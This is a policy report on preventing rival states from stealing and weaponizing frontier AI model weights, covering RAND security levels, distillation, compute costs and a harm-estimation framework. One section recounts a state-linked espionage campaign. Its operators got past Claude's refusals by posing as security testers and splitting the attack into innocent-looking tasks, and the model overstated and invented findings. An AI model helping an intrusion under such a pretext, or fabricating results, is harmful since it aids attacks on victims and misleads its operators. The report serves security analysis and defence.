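# Keeping rival states from weaponizing stolen AI models

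## Three reasons to guard model weights against theft

The most capable AI models cost a great deal to build and very little to copy. Such a model is stored as a very large file of numbers, and an intelligence service that copies the file can run the model on its own computers. People worry about this for at least three reasons. Criminals or terrorists could get hold of the model and do great harm with it. A rival state could use it to catch up in AI. A rival state could also use it as a weapon, to break into computer networks, advance a weapons programme, or run influence campaigns. This report is about the third danger, which is easy to miss as a separate problem because it overlaps with the other two.

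Most of the literature comes from the United States and concerns theft by China, but the reasoning applies just as well to a Chinese company guarding a model against American intelligence.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The American research organisation RAND focused its widely used security study on weights because producing them takes nearly everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data, and training methods (RAND, 2024). Reported training costs, excluding salaries and infrastructure, were $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

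By contrast, RAND put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). At that price, a thief could have generated a billion tokens for about $5,000. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but that is a small piece of information that many employees know, and an attacker might work it out from the weights themselves.

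Theft is also attractive because it removes most of the safeguards that a company puts around a model it rents out. Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the company's own servers and stay there when the weights are stolen. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it offers little protection against someone who holds them. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an interview that once an actor has the weights, almost nothing stops them from abusing the model (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

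A thief who steals a model's weights gets only that version of the model, not the data, code and staff that the developer will use to produce the next one. This limits the damage for some purposes but hardly at all for others.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class of attack a developer's defences can be expected to stop. Nevo gave the figures below for people and money in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

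| Attacker class | Kind of operation | Rough resources | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access | SL3 |
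| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". These include famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", meaning the ordinary work of many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

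The classes describe operations, so the same country can appear in two of them. The top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 covers the few operations a government cares about most. An attempt to steal a rival's best AI model could fall into either class, depending on how badly the government wants it.

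Defence against states begins at SL4, and the requirements rise steeply from there. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL5 the weights sit on a network that is isolated except for production use, and security takes priority over keeping the service running. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts RAND interviewed agreed fairly well about the lower levels but disagreed a lot about the top. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that past breaches show ordinary industry practice is not enough, but that people who consider defence hopeless also overstate their case, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed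 to get them.

### One stolen model, three goals

Suppose a company has just finished Model X. It finds and exploits software flaws about as well as a strong professional team, gives expert-level help with laboratory work, and writes persuasively in dozens of languages. The company sells access to it with safeguards in place. Then someone steals a copy of the weights. The kind and severity of the harm depend on who runs the copy and what they do with it.

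| | Non-state misuse goal | Lead-denial goal | Weaponization goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared thief or user | Criminals, terrorists, lone individuals, or anyone who passes Model X on to them | A rival state and its companies | A rival state's intelligence services, armed forces and weapons laboratories |
| Feared harm | Extortion, sabotage or mass killing by people who could not have managed it alone | The gap in AI capability closes, whatever the state then does with Model X | Intrusions, weapons or influence campaigns that the state could not otherwise have managed |
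| Success for the defender | No such person ever runs a working copy | The rival is still behind | The rival gains no hostile capability from Model X |

The company fails at the non-state misuse goal if a ransomware gang or a terrorist cell gets a working copy of Model X. The gang might break in, an employee might post the file online, or a foreign agency might steal the model and then sell it or lose it to other thieves. But if the agency keeps its copy secure and uses it only for itself, the company has not failed at this goal.

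The lead-denial goal is about relative position. If a rival's own best model is a year behind Model X, its engineers make up that year on the day they get the stolen model running. They can then use it in factories, in universities and to design their next model. The rival gains this ground even if nobody does anything an outsider would call abuse. The loss shrinks with time as the company builds something better, because the stolen copy does not improve by itself.

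The goal of preventing weaponization fails when the rival's hackers use Model X to get into an electricity company's network, or its weapons scientists use it to get past a problem that had held them up, and they could not have done so without it. A large state already has skilled hackers, weapons scientists and AI models of its own, so only what Model X adds counts as harm.

A theft can defeat one of the two state-related goals without defeating the other. A small country with almost no AI industry might steal Model X and use it to attack a neighbour's ministries. That would be weaponization, but the thief would remain far behind in AI and the company's home country would keep its lead. Or a major rival might use Model X only to design batteries and speed up its civil service. That would be a serious defeat for lead denial but, at least at first, would not be weaponization. I would not rely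 too much on the second example, since a state that holds the weights can change its mind about how to use them.

In practice, a single theft could defeat all three goals, and a defence that prevents it serves all three. The goals are still worth separating because the strongest defences are slow and expensive, and no company is likely to put every model behind them. Someone has to choose which models get SL4 or SL5 protection and for how long. A model that is superb at office work but mediocre at hacking and laboratory science would be valuable to a rival's economy and much less valuable to its spies. A narrower model with one dangerous skill could be more valuable to the spies. The same intelligence service would try to steal either model, so the two goals call for equally strong defences, but around partly different models.

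### Competition and abuse

Nevo drew part of this distinction in the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models comes out, and Nevo said it depends on what the attacker wants them for. If the concern is which countries have the best models for economic progress, newer models do make the theft matter less, although it might still have saved the thief years. But Nevo was more worried about someone using a model to do something terrible. A model capable of that is still dangerous when its developer has a better one a few months later.

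Strategic competition in this sense is the lead-denial goal. Abuse is harder to place, because Nevo did not say there whether the abuser was a state. Earlier in the conversation, Nevo had named terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchistic hacker groups as people who would use AI for harm. Nevo then described the dangers as bioweapons that could kill millions and attacks on critical infrastructure, and gave an organisation that believes in ideological violence as an example of who might get access. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists the same two harms, the loss of a country's technological advantage and, separately, "risks of systematic abuse".

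The gap would be harmless if defenders could afford to protect everything, because they could then keep every dangerous model from everybody. When they can't, the right defense depends on who would misuse the model, for at least two reasons. First, SL3 is meant to stop terrorist groups but not intelligence agencies. Second, the two start with very different capabilities. Model X might give a terrorist cell skills that none of its members have, while a major power already has thousands of trained people who would be using it.

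Nevo's point about time also needs adjusting when the abuser is a state. A terrorist cell can keep misusing Model X however good the company's next model is, so guarding the old weights stays worthwhile until an equally capable model is free to download. (RAND observes that once a developer publishes a model, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it.) With a rival state, guarding them may stop being worthwhile sooner, when the state's own laboratories produce a model as good as Model X. Until then, the stolen copy adds to what the state can do, whatever the company has released in the meantime. After that, it adds little. The weaponization goal therefore doesn't fit fully under either the non-state misuse goal or the lead-denial goal, because it concerns particular dangerous abilities, like the first, and depends on how far behind the rival is, like the second.

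### Has a state stolen frontier weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights was known up to December 2025. Public reporting from then until early December 2026 also appears to contain no confirmed case of a state stealing them.

Capable models have leaked before. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, though Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the company was then giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. In 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral posted an unreleased Mistral model online. Neither company had been guarding the weights closely, and no foreign government was behind either leak.

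Other incidents did not involve theft of the weights. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covered reports that company secrets had been stolen. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that a group of outsiders had reportedly been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission, through a contractor's credentials. They had access to a running model, and Anthropic said it saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. In September, three researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

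The accusation that comes closest to implicating a state is about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This produces an imitation, and the original weights never leave the developer. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of collecting billions of tokens of output from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies' complaint was also mainly about lead denial, since they wrote of a threat to American technological leadership.

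The evidence that a state could steal model weights is stronger than the evidence that one has. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Reuters could not verify the story and that Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded much of the point in its own risk report in August, where it put state attackers who use novel chains of unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

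The lack of a confirmed case is some reassurance, but not much. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even attacks that later become famous can go undetected for a long time. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which investigators attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the intruders spent about 14 months inside American government departments and large companies before anyone caught them. Whether a theft comes to light probably also depends on its purpose. A rival that stole Model X to help its industry might reveal the theft by releasing products that were suspiciously better than its earlier ones, while a rival that stole it for espionage or weapons work would have little reason to show it to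 anyone.

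## What stolen weights give a state that other access does not

A state can get a capable AI model without stealing one. It can rent one through customer accounts, download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run), or train its own, perhaps with help from a rival model's answers. The harm done by a theft is whatever the stolen copy adds to these options.

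| Route | What the state can do | Who can see the use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Use released models, within their safeguards | The developer, and any reseller in between | The developer or its government, within days |
| Download | Run and alter the model on its own network | No outsider | Nobody, though the developer may stop publishing new versions |
| Train | Anything its chips, data and researchers allow, including building the next model | No outsider, except when it queries a rival's model | Chip suppliers can slow it down, and rivals can block the queries |
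| Steal | Run and alter a rival's best model, possibly before release | No outsider, unless the theft comes to light | Nobody |

### GTG-1002, a campaign on rented access

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a state-sponsored group using a rented model. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

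People chose the targets. A framework the group had built then divided each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to copies of the model. The copies mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they found by intelligence value. The human operators mostly approved the next step. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

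Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how countries depend on foreign AI, reports that outside analysts thought the new part was the coordination and volume.

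The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims.

### The same campaign with stolen weights

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to carry out cyberattacks, so GTG-1002's operators posed as employees of security firms testing defences and had to make each job look innocent by itself. If they had instead run a stolen copy of the same model on their own servers, they could have removed the refusal training and told the model what the operation was for. That might also have improved the work, since an agent that knows the whole plan can choose its steps better than one that sees only fragments. But the refusals hindered this group little, because the pretence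 succeeded.

Refusals can be a bigger obstacle, even for people with good intentions. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to analyse data from a break-in by an AI agent. Leading American models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, citing Reuters). The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

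If the group had stolen the model's weights, its break-ins would have looked much the same, with the same tools and the same invented results. But over time it could have retrained its copy on records of its past operations, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to upload to a foreign company.

Detection would have changed most. Anthropic could see the activity against all 30 targets, so it could warn organisations that had noticed nothing. With no provider watching, each victim would have had to find its own intruder. Some probably would have. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But a bank that caught an intruder would have learned only about its own break-in, not about the other targets.

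Privacy also affects which jobs a state will give a model. Researchers in Unit 96941, a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, wrote in 2025 that other companies' models were unsuitable for classified information, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that the system could run entirely inside military networks. They could have put a stolen model directly onto those networks.

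Nobody could have banned the group from using a stolen copy either. It is less clear how much the bans achieved. Anthropic found evidence that the group had already given other teams lasting access to some networks, and closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a network. The group could also have opened new accounts or switched to another model. The ability to revoke access probably matters more to a state that wants to rely on a model for years, or during a war. In June 2026, a United States export directive led to the withdrawal of two models worldwide, which showed how quickly rented access can end.

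Finally, a thief can take a model that is not yet on sale. GTG-1002 used a product that the defenders could also buy. With an unreleased model, it might have found flaws that nobody else had the means to find. This advantage is temporary, because the developer can use the same model to warn software makers and will probably release that model or a better one.

### What a downloaded model already provides

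A state can also get most of these advantages from an open-weight model, which is free to download. The developer can't watch how the state uses it, take it back, or enforce refusals. Stealing a model therefore gives a state more than downloading one mainly when the stolen model is better at something the state wants to do.

Armed forces already find these models convenient. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* reports that Chinese military and security bodies at first preferred to build on Llama, the American company Meta's open model, but have since turned to Chinese ones. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement notices collected by two committees of the US House of Representatives. One from October 2024 asked for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. A project in May 2026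 required four Chinese model families to work on an internal network with no internet connection. In July the military specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice environment for hackers, and wanted it to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notices show what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China suggests that the gap in ability can close quickly. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars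 in computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

The committees want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Closed models also still lead on many cyber tests. But if the comparison with Mythos Preview is right, a state that stole that model in April would have gained about five months in this one skill over a state that waited.

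Developers could also stop releasing strong open-weight models. The joint report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A country with no leading developer of its own would then keep the copies it had but fall behind, which would make theft more attractive.

### Training a model on a rival's answers

A state that trains its own model depends least on others, but few can train one at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. Even China's models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to the Select Committee.

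Distillation can shorten the wait, and distillers often collect the stronger model's reasoning steps along with its answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in April 2026 that Chinese distillation campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

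The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September went much further. It names six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu) and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The companies reached American models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is, including a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When one path was blocked, automated systems switched to another.

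Alibaba's alleged campaign shows how hard this can be to detect. Anthropic accused people affiliated with the company of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), another version of the Reuters story. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

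The agencies recommend that American companies look for such patterns and share what they find with one another. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the copying less useful. A customer who rents access therefore also cannot be sure of getting the model's best answers.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was available before August 2025. Moonshot had also denied in July that it built Kimi K3 by distillation. These problems are a reason to treat the advisory's details with care, but they don't refute its general accusation, which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had said separately.

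Most of the abilities on the advisory's lists are commercial, such as legal work, customer service, creative writing and software engineering. The Reuters investigation gives better evidence about weaponization. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 of them. Cheung concluded that military scientists were capturing the reasoning of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions.

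The papers show that the Chinese military is interested in distillation and can do it, but not that it has copied the most dangerous abilities of a frontier model. Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5, which was years out of date by then. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to make training data for monitoring social media. Two other teams shrank image-recognition models to fit on drones and other military hardware, and neither AsiaOne nor the other version of the story says those models came from a rival.

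A distilled copy is also usually weaker than the original. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that the method is best understood as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system". Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, including those the developer never offered to customers. A distiller must know which abilities to ask for and get answers past the safeguards, and leaves a record of queries.

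### When a state's own developers help

A state with a strong AI industry may have an easier way than theft to get a model whose use no provider monitors. Annex A of the House committees' report concerns Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber operations branch. IANS reports that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, and they have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company.

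The report does not describe what the visitors discussed. The military had been trying to buy Zhipu's models for almost two years by then, so the meetings could have been about ordinary purchases. If the relationship is closer than that, the bureau might be able to get models before release, without safeguards and with engineers to help adapt them. That access would be better than stolen weights in every respect except the quality of the model. American agencies could seek the same kind of help from American companies, and would then have little reason to steal a Chinese model unless it could do something American models could not.

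### What the weights leave out

Stolen weights come without the developer's data, code and staff, and how much that matters depends on why the thief wanted them. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists possible motives. One is to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance, terrorism or weapons development, which comes closest to weaponization. Another is to get a model before its public release. A thief might also sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, though Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if free models are only a few months behind. Hacktivists might publish the weights out of conviction, but a state would probably avoid doing so because it would damage diplomatic relations.

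Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little about AI research from the weights, because they reveal the architecture and not much else. But if the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief might get research secrets out of it by asking. Banerjee also points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

Those secrets are a separate target with their own defences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's study of weight security, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer needs an eighth as much computing power to train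 an equally good model. Someone who steals only the weights gets whatever part of this know-how the weights reveal, and none of what comes later.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Weights can stay on a few secured servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and what employees know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain them, and the experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. A rival that wants to catch up may therefore do better to recruit a researcher than to copy the weights. A company can also protect weights more strongly than insights, for instance at the fourth security level for weights and the second for insights. That would be reasonable if the company is worried mainly about weaponization, except where an insight itself makes a dangerous ability easier to build.

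A state that steals a model's weights but lacks the developer's methods and staff will struggle to keep up with its rival, because it has to build each later model itself. It needs much less to carry out an attack. If the stolen model can break into a ministry's network this month, the hackers don't need to know how its developer trained it. A weapons laboratory that is stuck on a problem may need the model only until it has the answer.

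This difference would shrink if the stolen model could do AI research itself. Banerjee imagines a future GPT-8 that makes research inside OpenAI five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could use it for its own research and perhaps rediscover the methods it lacked. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance at such a theft, because developers would tighten security afterwards, but considers many chances quite possible. The country would still need hardware to run experiments, which the weights don't provide.

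### Hardware for hacking and for AI research

No public source gives the number of chips a stolen frontier model would need for a hacking campaign, but we can estimate it roughly. Developers of closed models keep their size secret, so we use Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, as a stand-in for Model X. Woodward and Rogoyski give its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. The other inputs below are round assumptions, except for the rate of activity, which Anthropic observed.

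| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | One byte per parameter; 140 gigabytes of memory per AI chip | 2,800 ÷ 140 = 20 chips |
| Run one copy | 12 more chips for working memory | 32 chips |
| Speed of one copy | 5,000 tokens per second, shared among many tasks | 5,000 tokens per second |
| Demand of the campaign | Five operations per second (Anthropic reported "multiple"), 1,000 tokens each | 5,000 tokens per second, or one copy |
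| Price | $40,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking | 32 × $40,000 = $1.28 million |

On these assumptions, 32 chips could run a campaign like GTG-1002 at its peak. They would cost well under the $10 million that a standard state operation (OC4) might have to spend, and they could be reused. Rental prices also suggest a low cost. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 with the best public model of early 2026. At that price, a hundred attempts against each of 30 targets would cost £195,000.

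Automating AI research takes far more chips. If a state wants 10,000 AI researchers working around the clock, each producing 50 tokens per second, it needs 500,000 tokens per second, which takes 100 copies of the model, or 3,200 chips. Many governments could afford that. But the researchers also have to test their ideas and use the good ones to train a new model. If this takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, then one chip completes about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations in that time, and the work needs roughly 290,000 chips.

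| Use of the stolen model | Chips | Cost at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign like GTG-1002 | 32 | $1.3 million |
| A campaign ten times as busy | 320 | $13 million |
| Automated research with a tenth of the assumed experiments and training | About 32,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Automated research with all of them | About 293,000 | $11.7 billion |

Any of these figures could be several times too high or too low. If Model X were five times the size of Kimi K3 and ran five times slower on each chip, the campaign would need 160 chips. Finding new flaws might take much more computation than GTG-1002 used, since that group relied on common tools. The research estimate is even less certain, because better methods could greatly reduce the need for experiments. Still, a hacking campaign would have to be about a thousand times as busy as GTG-1002's to need as many chips as the smaller research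 programme.

This means many more states could weaponize a stolen model than could use one to catch up. Banerjee uses Russia as an example of a country with too few chips to compete with OpenAI in selling access to a stolen model. But Russia would not need data centres on OpenAI's scale to run 32 chips, or even 320. Export controls may well slow a programme that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are unlikely to keep a determined intelligence service from getting a few hundred. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds evidence that the Chinese military is seeking advanced American-designed chips, and warns that looser controls would help it. Most other states could only weaponize a stolen model, but China, which already has one of the two largest stocks of computing power, could also use it to catch up.

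## How to estimate the harm one theft adds

A state needs at most a few hundred chips to attack another country's networks with a stolen model, which means many states are possible thieves, though they would not all do the same damage. A country whose own developers are nearly as good as the victim's might gain little from the theft, while a country without such developers might gain a lot but find the weights harder to get. Comparing them takes several guesses, which are easier to debate one at a time.

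### The terms of the estimate

For each thing a state might do with the model, multiply four terms, then add up the results:

> added harm = chance of theft × chance of use × (yearly harm with the stolen model − yearly harm with the best alternative) × years the advantage lasts

The best alternative is the strongest model the state could give the same hackers or scientists without theft. The difference in brackets is therefore the added uplift, expressed as damage. The years run until the state gets an equal model some other way or defences adapt, whichever comes first. If the advantage fades gradually, adding up the difference month by month is more accurate.

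This is only a way to organize the argument, not an established formula, and its result is no better than the guesses behind it. It assumes that the theft does not change how willing the state is to attack. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of attacking a neighbour with its own tools, doing 100 units of harm, but a 90 per cent chance with a stolen model, doing 120. The theft then adds 0.9 × 120 − 0.6 × 100 = 48 units. If the chance were 90 per cent in both cases, it would add only 18. Where a theft is likely to make a state bolder, the estimate should use a separate probability for each case.

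| Term | What people can measure | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | How well the defences hold up when hired testers attack them | How badly a state wants the model, and what the testers missed |
| Chance of use | How often the state has done similar things before | Whether it would do something it has never done |
| Harm with and without the stolen model | How both models score on the same tests | Rivals' unreleased models, the skill of their staff, and how much damage a better score leads to |
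| Years the advantage lasts | How long rivals took to match earlier models, and how fast organisations fix flaws | How long both will take next time |

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) published the closest existing method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this once with AI and once without, then subtract the second result from the first. They estimate the effects of a company releasing a model, so they have no term for theft and instead scale the result by how openly the company offers the model. All their inputs are their own informed guesses, which they call "author-calibrated priors".

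Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers, with state-level operators at the top. Their guess that AI raises the success rate only for the lower three matters a lot here. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack step by step in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using estimates from human experts for one and from language models playing experts for the rest. In these models, the AI of the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine, but it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. So it is unsettled whether states in general gain less from AI than criminals do.

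Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their nine human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that an attack succeeds. Money is also a poor measure of what states do. Anterola and colleagues start from a global figure of about $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year, which leaves out stolen intellectual property, one of the main things state hackers take.

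### The chance of theft

Security reviews give only a rough idea of this term. If the reviews Faisal describes are right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below SL3, a capable state that made a serious attempt would have a good chance of succeeding. But nobody can turn a security level into a percentage without knowing whether and how often the state will try, and there is no confirmed theft to estimate from.

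States that are good at hacking tend to be good at building AI, because both depend on a large pool of technical talent. China is good at both. *Not Out of Control* (Herpig 2026), a study of Chinese cyber campaigns, cites a Dutch military intelligence assessment that China's offensive abilities are now probably on a par with those of the United States. The states most likely to succeed at the theft may therefore already have the best alternatives to a stolen model.

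### What the stolen model adds

State hackers already get a lot of help from models that are free to download. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes findings by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after delegating reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. If such a group stole a better model, only the increase beyond this higher volume would count as harm added by the theft.

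The model a rival would use without the theft may also be better than outsiders think. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said it was "quite possible" that Chinese developers privately had very good models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If so, an analyst who compares the stolen model only with public Chinese ones would overestimate the harm. Outsiders also can't be sure what models American agencies have, because some of the agencies' arrangements with American developers are not public.

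Human skill is part of the baseline too, though it may matter less than it used to. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. This is probably an overstatement for the most difficult operations, which also need spies, patience and knowledge of the target. But if it is even partly true, the difference between attackers depends more on the quality of their models, and a state with excellent hackers and a mediocre model has more to gain from stealing a good one.

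### How long the advantage lasts

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, Axios reported. An overall estimate can be misleading, because rivals catch up in different skills at different times. A thief who took Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have gained about five months in building exploits, but only about two in finding security flaws. Security researchers cited in OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* said that by June a new model from Zhipu could match the latest American models at finding flaws, though it still lagged at other tasks. Distillation can shorten the time a thief gains even further.

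Better defences could also end the advantage, but probably not soon. In a joint report covered by CyberScoop, three security organisations conclude that in the near term attackers with AI will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. AI can help defenders find flaws, but it speeds up repairs much less in places like hospitals and power stations that cannot easily switch off their equipment.

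The harm can continue after the state loses its advantage. It might use the stolen model for six months to find secret flaws in widely used software, then store them. Herpig describes such a stockpile in China, where people who find new vulnerabilities must report them to the state. If a state found 40 flaws and 80 per cent of the remaining ones stayed secret and unrepaired each year, it would still have about 26 after two years (40 × 0.8 × 0.8). The estimate should therefore count the harm from whatever the state does or acquires while it is ahead, even if that harm comes later.

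How fast a stockpile of software flaws loses its value is one of the few quantities in this estimate for which data exist. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of several hundred flaws in Chrome and Firefox within three years. That was long before AI could search for flaws at scale. Today a stockpile probably loses its value faster, especially if the developer of the stolen model uses its own copy to search the same software.

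### A worked example with three thieves

All the figures in this example are invented. One point of harm equals the damage from one serious intrusion, such as a long break-in at a ministry. The example has three thieves, who would all use the stolen model for hacking. State A has its own near-frontier developers and excellent hackers. State B has skilled hackers but no frontier developer, so it relies on open-weight models. The third thief is a criminal group that extorts money from companies.

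| | State A | State B | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of use | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Yearly harm with the stolen model | 120 | 80 | 30 |
| Yearly harm with the best alternative | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Years the advantage lasts | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
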